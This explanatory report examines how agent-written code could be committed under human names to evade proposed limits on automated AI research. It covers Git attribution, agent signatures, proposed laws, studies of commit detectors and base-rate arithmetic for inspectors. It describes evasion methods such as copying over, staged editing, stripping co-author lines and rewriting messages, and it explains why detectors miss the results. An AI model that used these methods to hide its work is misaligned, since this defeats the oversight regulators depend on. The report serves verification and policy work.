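# Committing agent-written code under human names to evade limits on AI research

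## What the evasion is and which rules it would break

Re-committing means recording AI-written code under a person's name to hide the AI's part. It would matter under any law or treaty that limits how much AI research AI systems may do, because inspectors would have to find out who did the work, and a software project's change history is one of the first places they would look. No international agreement limiting automated AI research is in force as of December 2026, but legislators, researchers and campaigners have proposed several limits. A false record of authorship would defeat some of these and make almost no difference to others.

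In a hypothetical case, a company that trains large AI models has accepted a limit on automated research. It is a declared laboratory, meaning that it has identified itself to the inspectors and accepts monitoring. An engineer there asks a coding agent to find out why training runs waste time between steps. The agent reads the training code, changes forty lines in three files, runs the tests, fixes the one that fails, and reports that the same run now takes a tenth less time. The engineer contributed only a two-sentence request, but moves the forty lines into a personal copy of the code and saves them under their own name. An inspector who reads the project's history a month later sees that the engineer made training faster and finds no sign that an agent was involved.

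Many programmers already commit agent-written code under their own names without deceiving anyone, because no rule requires them to say who wrote it. The practice is an evasion only when a limit on AI research exists and a programmer wants to get around it.

### How a project records who wrote what

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a folder of files with the history of every change to them. A version-control program, usually Git, records that history as a series of commits. Each commit is a saved set of changes with a date, an identifying code and a short commit message explaining the change ("Fix crash when the data file is empty"). It also has an author field, which holds a name and an email address.

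A commit's author field is weak evidence of who wrote the code, because Git fills it in from a setting on the programmer's own computer and doesn't verify it. Some organisations also require a cryptographic signature, which shows that whoever made the commit held a particular secret key. This makes it harder for outsiders to impersonate an employee, but it can't detect an employee signing code that an agent wrote, since the key and the name are both genuine.

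Programmers usually keep work in progress on a branch, a parallel line of history that leaves the main version unchanged until the work is ready. The programmer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main version, on the service that hosts the repository. It shows the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. Colleagues comment on it, automatic tests run, and someone authorized to approve the merge does so. This adds a record of who proposed the change, who reviewed it and when, stored on a server rather than on the programmer's laptop.

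A coding agent is an AI system that reads a repository, edits files, runs tests and revises its work with little human input. Older completion tools suggested the next few words or lines while a person typed, whereas an agent can take an instruction in ordinary language and return a finished branch. Many agents add an agent signature, a mark such as a "Co-Authored-By" line in the commit message. The service behind the agent can also keep a session log, a record of what somebody asked and what the agent produced. The engineer in the example falsified the repository but left the session log unchanged, and much of what an inspector could hope to find depends on the mismatch between the two.

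The engineer moved the agent's text across unchanged (copying over). A person could also type the agent's lines again by hand (re-typing), or split the agent's change into a series of edits that looks like human work (staged editing). All three methods produce human-attributed code, meaning code that the repository records as a person's work, whoever wrote it.

### Limits on the subject and limits on the author

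Whether any of this breaks a rule depends on whether the rule is a topic rule, which restricts what people research no matter who does the research, or an authorship rule, which restricts who or what does it.

The most detailed topic rule so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that works on the risk of human extinction from advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also prohibit research into better AI algorithms and research that would undermine the monitoring.

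The research ban exists because more efficient methods would otherwise undermine the limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²², the level below which nobody monitors, in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about 7.2-fold, equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

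Under such a ban, a new training algorithm is unlawful whether a professor devises it, an agent devises it, or an agent devises it and a professor signs for it. The checks would also give the same result whoever was listed as the author. Inspectors would confirm that permitted medium-scale training uses only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up paper that catalogues 28 candidate verification mechanisms, proposes that an AI reviewer screen all code at high-risk organisations and flag, for instance, a novel training algorithm.

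Human names can still lower suspicion under a topic rule if inspectors treat heavy use of agents as a reason to look harder. But an employee who puts their name on an agent's banned algorithm creates evidence against themselves, and Scher thinks penalties for banned research could plausibly include prison sentences.

An authorship rule might cap the share of research that AI leads, or require that a person write or direct every change to training code. Such a rule is attractive because research on any subject could continue, at roughly the speed of the people doing it. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but a rule aimed at agents would leave human scientists alone. It would also shift surveillance from people to AI systems, and Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems meets fewer legal and moral objections than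 intensive monitoring of people.

An authorship rule is much harder to check, because the breach lies in how the code was produced. The forty lines in the example would be lawful if the engineer had written them, and they break the rule only because the agent did. Their style may offer a hint, but the author field is the repository's main record of who wrote them, and re-committing falsifies that field. The more a regime relies on authorship, the more damage re-committing can do, from close to none under a pure research ban to nearly total under a cap that inspectors check by counting names.

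An agreement signed now would probably mix the two kinds of rule, limiting the use of agents as well as banning research. Scher and colleagues meant their agreement to take effect before anyone built AI that could automate AI research. If such systems already existed, they write, governments would have to control inference (the running of trained models) as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. Seven months later, Scher expected that by the time an agreement came into force, AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research and development, "perhaps all of it".

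This shift also weakens the checks on people. The draft agreement relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which is practical because few people, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands, can contribute to frontier research. Agents are easy to copy and harder to detect than researchers. If agents do most of a laboratory's work but the code is committed under human names, a small staff appears to have done all of it, and interviewers who believe this will question people who know little about the code attributed to them.

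### What a share-based limit would measure

An authorship rule that caps how much research AI may lead requires someone to measure how much it leads. In an imaginary laboratory, for example, agents might lead 25 per cent of the research and development and people the rest.

Suppose a regulator caps the AI-led share of a laboratory's work at 20 per cent and the true share is 25 per cent. To look compliant, the laboratory must relabel five percentage points of its work from agent-led to human-led. In general, if the true share is *s* and the cap is *c*, it must relabel *s* − *c* of all its work, which is (*s* − *c*)/*s* of its agent-led work. This assumes that the total stays the same and that every relabelled piece counts fully as human. With *s* at 25 per cent, the amounts are as follows.

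| Cap on the AI-led share | Work to relabel, as a share of all research | As a share of agent-led work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 15% | 60% |
| 1% | 24% | 96% |

A laboratory slightly over its cap has little to hide and can choose the least conspicuous pieces, but one far over must disguise nearly everything its agents do. Each disguised piece takes someone's time and leaves traces. The problem also grows as agents do more of the work. If their true share rose to 60 per cent under an unchanged cap of 20 per cent, two-thirds of their work would need a human name.

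"Led" is harder to define than it looks. In the opening example, the agent did all the programming, but the engineer picked the problem. Counting lines or commits would credit the agent with the whole change, while rating who led the work might credit the engineer with some of it. The two measures can differ widely. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies already claimed that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code, but that claim leaves open who chose the problems and judged the results. A cap on AI-written code and a cap on AI-led work could therefore start to restrict research at different times.

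Commits are easy to count, but re-committing agent-written code under human names directly corrupts the count. A rating of leadership has to draw on more material, such as experiment plans, discussions and session logs, so a false author field corrupts only one of its inputs. However, the rater has to see the other material, and most of it stays inside the company. A laboratory that rated itself under a cap would have a reason to want a low rating.

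### The proposals as of December 2026

Political interest in such limits is recent. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 according to a 2 August post by the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace that development,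 but did not propose a limit or a way to measure one. They may have had in mind a reliable way to tell an agent's work from a person's, and the tools should include one.

By September the demands were more specific, and most concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. On 28 September, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) gave the response of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme technological risks, to a joint statement on frontier AI by several heads of state. It backed a call by the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, for countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, until research has made it safe. A few days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar,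 Sanders*, 2026). Such a ban is close to a pure topic rule because it depends on what a company builds, so a human name in the commit history would be no defence.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was planning a Human Control Over AI Act at the same time. It would ban models that recursively self-improve until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relies on a summary that Khanna had shared with the broadcaster CNBC, so the exact wording of the ban is unclear, as is how much human involvement would exempt a project. Two of the planned provisions are still relevant to re-committing. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled logging, safeguards, kill switches or containment would face criminal penalties. The logging penalty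 is relevant because a false commit is much safer for the person behind it if no session log survives to contradict it.

Newer proposals have come mostly from California and the House of Representatives. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes this as a scenario in which a model can design its successor "without human input". That wording would be easy to get round as a legal test, because a single real decision by one employee is human input. A company with a commit history full of staff names would have the beginnings of a defence without having hidden very much.

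The SAFE AI Act comes closest of any federal text to an authorship rule. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to stay within limits on the growth of capabilities or on the inputs to development. They conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

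Under the SAFE draft, committing an agent's code under a human name would misrepresent oversight more than authorship. A commit from somebody who pasted in the code without reading it looks the same as one from somebody who checked every line. Whether this broke the draft's rules would depend on what oversight CAISI accepted as "meaningful". Most of the draft's measures would also take effect only after 18 months. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, focus on evaluating finished models, so a false author field would hardly affect compliance with them.

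California's legislators came closest to setting a numerical limit. On 7 December, state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may use for recursive self-improvement. Companies would report their computing use monthly, independent evaluators would verify the reports, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the cap every quarter. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced the same day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

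Becker's cap applies to computing power, so the names on commits could matter only by affecting which jobs count toward it. A run that tests an agent's idea uses the same chips in the same way as a run that tests an engineer's idea. If the regulator counts only the agent's run as self-improvement, the commit behind each run becomes part of the evidence for telling them apart, and a false name can keep an agent's run out of the capped total. If the regulator counts all work on successor models, regardless of who thought of it, a false name doesn't change the total.

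The bill would also make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. If the new model wrote training code during that period and the code was committed under an engineer's name, the commit would hide that the model had done work the rule temporarily bars it from doing.

### Who would do it, and what inspectors need to know

Scher lists the actors most likely to break a research ban: secret state projects, established companies already known to the authorities, and rogue academics with few resources. Re-committing agent-written code under human names is mainly useful to the established companies, because a secret project has no inspectors reading its repository until it is discovered.

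A company might act on its own because of the competitive pressure that the July signatories described. It would then have to hide the practice from its own government as well as from foreign inspectors. A state might instead direct a declared laboratory to do it. Managers would then have official backing, domestic inspectors might ignore the practice, and an employee who talked could face prosecution at home. Foreign inspectors would have to rely much less on people speaking openly and much more on records.

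How much either case should worry them depends on three things. The first is the evidence that copying over, re-typing and staged editing each leave in the repository, the session logs, the experiment records and the memories of staff. The second is relay time, the human hours spent passing changes through a person's account, which reduces the speed that makes agents worth using. The third is strategic value, meaning whether a company or state that has promised to go slower would find the remaining speed worth the risk of exposure.

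There are no case histories because no laboratory has yet been bound by a limit of this kind. The best substitutes are the texts of the proposed rules, simple models of time and cost, and open-source software, where anyone can study how agent-written code ends up under human names.

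## How agent-written code ordinarily ends up under human names

Agent-written code usually ends up under a person's name because of where the agent runs. An agent on a vendor's servers tends to commit under its own account. An agent on the programmer's computer commits through the programmer's copy of Git, so a programmer who has never thought about attribution will have their name on every commit the agent makes.

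### Signatures and the settings that control them

Copilot coding agent runs on GitHub's servers and is listed as the author of its commits, with the person who gave it the task as co-author. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit message now contains a permanent link to the session log, so an auditor can trace a line of code to the request behind it.

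Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, commits under the developer's account when it runs on the developer's machine. By default it ends the commit message with a line naming the model that did the work, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 4.6". Anthropic's documentation explains how to reword or hide this line. Other agents vary. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a guide for researchers who study agents through the traces they leave, describes agents that run the commit command and write the message themselves, and may or may not mention their own part. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely GitHub projects have adopted agents, notes that users can disable all such marks through configuration files.

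In Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, cloud agents always commit as "Cursor Agent" and list the user as co-author. The local agent commits as the user and adds a "Made with Cursor" line, which users can turn off. One user turned it off, kept seeing the agent's name, and reported a bug. Cursor replied in the forum thread *Commit attribution opt-out ignored* that the setting had never applied to cloud agents. The same person can therefore have some commits under "Cursor Agent" and others under their own name with no mention of Cursor.

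People who remove the line give ordinary reasons. The user who opened the thread *Allow disabling "Made-with: Cursor" commit trailer* wanted plain, professional messages and pointed out that some teams forbid any mention of AI tools. Instructions on the website VelvetShark, updated in November 2026, mention personal projects, contribution rules at work and wanting to keep an AI out of one's public GitHub record. Cursor defended its setting in *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?* by saying that some customers want to track AI help and others don't want to see it.

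Vendors also change whether their tools credit the agent by default. In March 2026 Microsoft added an option to its editor Visual Studio Code, initially off, that credits Copilot as co-author of commits containing AI-written code. In April Microsoft turned it on for everyone without a release note, according to the news site It's FOSS, and developers found Copilot credited on commits that they had written themselves, some of them with Copilot disabled. After complaints the company made the credit opt-in again in version 1.119, as TechRadar reported. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, a study of commits in 1,226 repositories, note that the default changed in three consecutive releases. An inspector who saw Copilot credits surge and then collapse that spring could have been seeing only the effect of software updates. The episode also shows that a commit can wrongly credit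 an agent with a person's work.

A signature can also disappear after the programmer has left it in place. Many projects squash a pull request's commits into one, and the new commit's message may not keep the co-author lines. For this reason *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI's role in fixing security flaws, treats every signature as a declaration and avoids the term "verified authorship".

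### How much code this affects

Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, measured mislabelling in AIDev, a dataset that classifies GitHub pull requests as human or AI work by who submitted them. Of the 6,618 pull requests classified as human, 334 (5.0 per cent) contained explicit marks of AI tools, such as a co-author line with a tool's name, a "Generated with" line or a link to an agent's session. The count excludes generic co-author and sign-off lines, which people routinely use for one another and which would have roughly tripled the figure. The 5.0 per cent is a minimum, because agent-written pull requests still counted as human if the people who submitted them had switched the signature off or removed the evidence.

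A much larger count shows that the number of agent commits found depends heavily on where one looks. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four signs of agent use: agents' own accounts, text in commit messages, tool names that developers append to their own author name, and configuration files that agents leave in a project. In the data up to October 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching only for Claude's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3 per cent. Nearly all the others were recognisable only because a signature had survived in the commit message.

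Some tools left almost no trace in commits. In December 2024, 28,909 projects contained Cursor's configuration file, but Khosravani and Mockus found no commits with Cursor's mark. They call such agents silent and treat their own totals as a lower bound. By April 2026, 21,078 projects contained Claude's configuration files, and 63.6 per cent of those had some commits with Claude's marks. The rest had either set the agent up and not used it, or used it without signatures. An inspector can't tell which from the files alone, but the files are a reason to ask, whatever name is in the author field.

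Neither study had a known true figure to check its counts against. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) happens to provide one. In that project, agents wrote a 126,367-line computer-checkable proof of a result in quantum complexity theory. People set the goals, settled disagreements with the published proof and checked the final statements, but wrote none of the code. The agents' true share of the code in the project's 2,778 commits is therefore 100 per cent.

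In the repository, however, only 464 commits are under an agent's account. Another 324 are under a person's account with an agent as co-author, and the remaining 1,990, about 72 per cent of the total, show a person's name and no agent. In the early months the agents ran in the researchers' own terminals and inherited their Git identities. The team set up separate accounts and co-author lines only later, and had not meant to conceal anything. Agents using developers' credentials also wrote 782 code review replies that appear to come from people.

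If this project had been under a 20 per cent cap on AI-written commits, an inspector who counted author names would have put the agents' share at 16.7 per cent and passed it. One who also counted co-author lines would have found 28.4 per cent, a modest breach. Counting author names understated the agents' share by a factor of six, though nobody was trying to mislead anyone. This was a single project by a small team, and a laboratory with a compliance department would presumably configure its agents earlier.

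The laboratories that a limit would bind use agents far more heavily than open-source projects do. In the popular repositories that Horikawa and colleagues sampled, signed agent commits made up about 6 per cent of the total between June 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic reported in the October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. LeMagIT covered the figure under the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The first figure counts only signed work and the second is the company's own total, but that difference can't explain the whole gap.

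If Anthropic's engineers run Claude Code on their own machines with its ordinary settings, most of the code it writes has a person's name in the author field. At a company like this, the author field is better evidence of who was responsible for a change than of who wrote it. An inspector who picked a human-attributed commit at random would probably find agent-written code, but that would not prove evasion. To produce the 90 per cent figure, the company must have some internal method of telling agents' work from its staff's, and an inspector could begin by asking for that method and the underlying data.

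### A dispute that the repository could not settle

Open-source maintainers already accuse contributors of passing off agents' work as their own. Horikawa and colleagues describe a contributor to open-tv, a media player, who submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and the contributor replied that AI tools had supplied only autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment.

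The commits carried no agent signature, so everyone had to judge from the change itself. Its size probably counted most against it, since 8,770 lines is a lot to submit to a volunteer project at once. But a determined person could also write that much over several months, and the repository would look the same. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that the available evidence doesn't establish whether an agent or a person wrote the change. Some detectors work without signatures, but they make too many mistakes to decide a single case like this.

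The maintainer didn't need to resolve it, because a maintainer may refuse any contribution for any reason. An inspector who accuses a laboratory, or the state behind it, needs evidence that will persuade people who don't want to believe the accusation, and 240 endorsements wouldn't be enough.

### When a missing signature would be a violation

A missing signature is evidence of a breach only if someone had a duty to supply it. The Linux kernel project has taken a step toward creating such a duty. Its guidelines on AI coding assistants set out an "Assisted-by" line for commit messages, which gives the agent's name and the model version. *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits* (PeskyPotato, 2026), a blog post by a programmer who wants to avoid heavily AI-written projects, argues that the disclosure belongs in the commit itself, because programs can easily read it there and a note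 in the pull request would probably get lost.

An inspector enforcing a limit on AI research would also want agent use disclosed, but the limit would need a stricter rule than a volunteer project does. If only agent users have to disclose, a commit without a disclosure could be a person's work or an agent's work that went unreported. If engineers had to state for every commit to training code whether an agent or a person wrote it, anyone who submitted an agent's code as their own would be making a false statement. Prosecutors and treaty bodies have much more experience with false statements than with missing co-author lines.

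Most of the settings needed to require signatures on agent-written code already exist. Organisations can enforce Claude Code's signature settings so that users cannot override them, and Cursor's business customers can do the same. In the thread *Cursor CLI ignores attribution config settings*, a user whose opt-out had no effect found that the company's team settings forced the attribution line on for everyone. A law could require laboratories to switch signatures on in this way, and a missing signature could then no longer be explained as personal preference.

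Inspectors should look at these settings before they count commits. Claude Code's shared project settings are stored in the repository, so Git records when somebody changed them and under whose account. To hide signatures across a whole company, a laboratory's IT staff would have to deploy a policy, which is much harder to explain than one engineer's dislike of clutter. In the project by Lu and colleagues, signatures were missing at the start and appeared later, as one would expect from people learning to use their tools. If a laboratory's signatures instead disappeared in the month a cap took effect, that would justify an inquiry, though the trouble with Visual Studio Code is a reason not to treat it as proof.

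Such a duty would also catch honest people. Lu and colleagues would have made 1,990 false declarations by neglecting a setting. A workable rule would need to let people correct the record and to penalize only declarations they knew were false.

### Recording authorship as the code is written

Horikawa and colleagues recommend that companies building agents record attribution at the moment of the commit, because no later analysis can recover a signature that somebody has removed. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, starts recording earlier, while the agent is still working. Each time a supported agent edits a file or runs a command, it automatically runs a small program that compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. If the programmer then edits the files by hand, Git AI marks the lines they change as human.

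When the programmer commits, Git AI combines these marks into a log and attaches it to the commit as a git note, a separate record that Git keeps beside a commit without changing it. The log records which agent session wrote which lines. In the example on Git AI's website, one session wrote lines 1 to 8 and 10 to 21 of a file, and a second wrote line 9 and lines 22 to 30. For each session, the log also records the agent, the model, the person who ran it and the location of the full session log. The author field still shows only the person, but with the log attached it no longer gives a false impression. Git AI also carries the log over when programmers squash or rearrange commits, which prevents most of the accidental losses described above, although its documentation lists a few Git operations that it doesn't yet cover.

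Git AI relies on agents to report their own work. Its makers call detecting AI code "an anti-pattern", and the tool does not guess which code is AI-written or log keystrokes. That is sensible for its intended customers, companies that want to know how much of their agents' code survives review. They have good reason to collect accurate data, and their employees would resent having their keystrokes recorded. But the tool labels any code that no agent reported as "human", so an inspector reading the log cannot tell a line written by a person from an agent-written line that went unreported.

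A laboratory evading a limit would decide which machines have the extension and which of its own agents report to the extension, and it would store the notes. Git AI has to rewrite notes whenever the history changes, so a later alteration isn't suspicious in itself. Git AI is also now part of OpenAI, one of the companies that a cap on automated research would most likely bind. Nothing suggests that OpenAI would tamper with it, and inspectors can read the code because it is open source, but they can't learn from the code whether the extension was running on a particular laptop at a particular time.

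Part of this problem has a technical remedy. Each time a programmer commits, the laboratory could send inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the note, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the note. The laboratory could not then secretly rewrite its notes a year later, and the inspectors would learn nothing about the code itself, which a laboratory would want to keep secret. Fingerprints don't help inspectors find code that no agent reported. For that, they need a record of what the models produced, kept by a system that the people making the commits don't control.

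## Copying agent code into a human's commits

The easiest way to put a person's name on an agent's work is to copy the finished code to a new branch and commit it under that name. This takes a few minutes, whether the agent worked for ten minutes or ten hours.

When somebody copies only an agent's finished code into a new branch, the branch lacks the agent's account name or co-author line, the link to the session log, and the commits that the agent made along the way. Ghaleb found that 97 per cent of Copilot's pull requests open with a commit titled "Initial plan", which would be missing from the new branch. The code's text and size stay the same, and the agent's description of the change remains if the person reuses it. The branch also lacks the earlier drafts that a programmer might have committed. Inspectors who can read the session logs may find the same code there, but those who have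 only the repository must rely on the code's text and size, the description and the absence of drafts.

### Testing detectors on commits without signatures

Nobody has published a collection of commits into which people secretly copied agent code, because the people who could label those commits are hiding them. Researchers have instead taken commits that agents signed, removed the signatures, and tested whether a program can still identify them as agent-written.

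In October 2026, Horikawa and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 repositories. About 5 million of these date from before coding agents were in use, and the researchers used them mainly to see how people's commits have changed. The remaining 2.8 million date from June 2025 to August 2026 and include 169,761 commits by five agents: Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules. Claude Code made 83 per cent of the agent commits.

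The researchers then masked the signatures. They deleted every line that contained an agent credit, a notice that a tool had generated the code, a link to a vendor's site or text from a vendor's template, and they replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They trained their detectors on some repositories and tested them on others, so that a detector could not score well by learning one project's habits. They labelled a commit "human" whenever it carried no recognised signature. Some of these commits must be unsigned agent work, and the researchers can't say whether the mislabelling makes the detectors look better or worse than they are.

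A detector gives each commit a score. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. To accuse anybody, an inspector also has to pick a threshold and flag every commit that scores above it. Recall is the share of agent commits flagged, precision is the share of flagged commits that agents wrote, and the false-positive rate is the share of human commits flagged.

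The best detector on the full test set compared the words in each commit's message and code, giving more weight to distinctive ones. It reached an AUC of 0.859, so it usually ranked an agent's commit above a person's. Agents had written 5.9 per cent of the commits in this test. At a threshold chosen on separate data, the detector missed about half of the agents' commits (recall 0.497), and about two-thirds of its flags fell on commits labelled human (precision 0.332).

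More capable detectors did not do much better. Horikawa and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, 16 labelled examples and a balanced sample of 4,000 commits to classify. It reached an AUC of 0.802, compared with 0.799 for the word-based detector on the same sample. A neural network that other researchers had trained on code reached 0.846, but its precision would have been only 0.169 at the real share of agent commits.

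### Most of the signal is in the message

The detectors relied mainly on how the agents described their changes. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message has 73 words and the median human message has 10. One detector used 32 measured features, such as message length, file types and indentation. Without the message features, its AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.645, while removing any other group of features made almost no difference. A detector using only message word count, lines changed and files changed reached an AUC of 0.789.

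The code alone gave an AUC of 0.716 with the word-based method and 0.589 with the neural network. Much of that came from size, because agents tend to make bigger changes. When the researchers compared commits from the same repository, language and month, with messages and changes of similar size, the 32-feature detector's AUC for Claude Code fell to 0.543, barely better than chance. The word-based detector's was 0.600, or 0.533 from the code alone. Copilot remained somewhat easier to detect, at 0.692 and 0.737.

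An engineer who moves an agent's code into a commit has to supply a message anyway, and ten words in the engineer's usual style would remove most of what the detectors used, making copied code harder for inspectors to find. Horikawa and colleagues warn that detecting masked commits is not the same as detecting undisclosed use. The masked commits still had the agent's own prose and often its workflow. The detectors' results on code alone, an AUC of 0.716 with a recall of 0.388 and a precision of 0.146, are probably a better guide to how well they would find copied code.

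The detectors also did poorly on agents that were not in their training data. When the researchers left out Claude Code, the word-based detector's AUC for Claude Code commits was 0.524, and the 32-feature detector's was 0.702. At a threshold chosen on the other agents, the 32-feature detector caught one Claude Code commit in 200. An outside inspector would face this problem at any laboratory whose engineers use an unreleased internal model, because the inspector would have no examples of the model's work to train on unless the laboratory supplied them.

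Performance also varied over time. A detector that the researchers trained on data from June 2025 and then froze had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip coincided with a change in how Copilot's work reached the main branch. The share of its messages with an "Initial plan" line fell from 26.3 per cent in February 2026 to 8.8 per cent in April. The detector had apparently been relying on a by-product of GitHub's workflow, which copying the code into a human's commits would remove.

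### Why other studies report higher scores

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reported an F1 score of 97.2 per cent. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. The classifier sorted 33,580 pull requests among five agents, assuming that one of them had written each. The study included no human work, so the score doesn't measure how well the classifier can tell whether an agent was involved, which an inspector needs to know.

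The result also depended on which agents were common. OpenAI's Codex had written 65 per cent of the pull requests and was very easy to recognise. Claude Code had written 1.4 per cent, and the classifier found only 57 per cent of those. The most useful feature was how often commit messages ran to several lines, but some did so only because of the agent's signature. In his later study, *AgenTag*, Ghaleb found that 55 per cent of Copilot's messages had several lines, but only 2 per cent did after he removed the co-author lines and other marks.

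*AgenTag* is the better comparison because it also included human pull requests. Its detector separated equal numbers of agent and human pull requests with an F1 of 0.89 after the marks were removed. The title and description alone gave 0.85, and the code alone gave 0.65. Ghaleb then used only repositories that contained both kinds and tested the detector on repositories it had not trained on. The score for the title and description fell to 0.81, which is still much better than a precision of 0.332 would suggest.

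A pull request contains more prose than a commit, since it has a title, a description and often several commit messages. The two studies also had different mixes of agents. Most of Ghaleb's agent pull requests came from Codex, which Horikawa and colleagues excluded because they could not reliably identify its commits. Most of their agent commits came from Claude Code, which was the hardest agent to recognise in Ghaleb's data. His F1 for it fell from 0.717 to 0.446 when he removed its marks.

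The biggest reason is the balance between agent and human work in the test set. When half of the test cases are agents' work, a moderate false-positive rate barely lowers precision. Horikawa and colleagues also scored their detectors on a balanced sample, and their best F1 was 0.780, almost the same as the 0.769 that Ghaleb had reported for commit messages. The choice of measure matters too. On the full test set, the detector with a precision of 0.332 had an F1 of 0.919 when the scores for the human and agent classes were weighted by class size, because most commits were human and it classified most of those correctly.

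Detectors that examine only code, without messages, also do worse on unfamiliar material. *CoDet-M4* (Orel, Azizov and Nakov, 2025) describes a detector that reached an F1 of about 98.7 per cent on the kinds of code it had seen in training. Its score fell to 55 per cent on short programs and fragments, which it had not trained on, and to 39 per cent on code that a person had started and a model had completed or rewritten. Copied code can easily end up in that mixed category, because an engineer may tidy it before committing.

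A much larger test the next year had no better results. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, assembled 2 million samples from 77 models and tested detectors on unfamiliar languages and kinds of software, including research code. They judged performance "far below practical usability". *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes one team's entry in a competition on the same problem, which scored 0.993 on its validation data and 0.845 on unseen languages and domains. In a task with very unequal classes, a model reached 88.4 per cent accuracy with an F1 of 0.086 averaged equally over the classes. A program can get that result by giving the most common answer nearly every time. An inspectorate offered a detector with a headline accuracy should therefore ask what share of the test commits came from agents.

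### From a flag to an accusation

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of commits that agents wrote, as well as on the detector. Suppose an inspector runs the best detector on 10,000 commits, of which agents wrote 590, the same 5.9 per cent as in the test. With a recall of 0.497, it flags 293 of the 590. Because its precision is 0.332, it also flags about 590 of the 9,410 human commits (the match with the number of agent commits is a coincidence), a false-positive rate of about 6.3 per cent. An inspector who opened a case on every flag would open about 880 cases, wrongly accuse an engineer in about 590 of them, and miss 297 agent commits.

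Now suppose that agents wrote half of the 10,000 commits and the error rates stay the same. The detector flags 2,485 agent commits and about 315 human ones, so its precision is about 0.89. Precision is higher than before only because there are more agent commits to find and fewer human commits to flag by mistake.

| True share by agents | Agent commits flagged | Human commits flagged | Precision |
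|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 293 | about 590 | 0.33 |
| 17.2% | 855 | about 520 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 2,485 | about 315 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 4,473 | about 63 | 0.99 |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that 17.2 per cent of the pull requests submitted in its sample in the second quarter of 2026 had traceable AI use. This figure is for pull requests rather than commits, so it is only a rough guide to the base rate. The last row is closer to the situation at a leading laboratory whose agents commit under their users' names.

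If agents wrote 90 per cent of the commits, a detector with a precision of 0.99 would be only modestly better than picking commits at random. A clean result would mean even less, because agents would have written 83 per cent of the about 5,460 commits the detector left unflagged.

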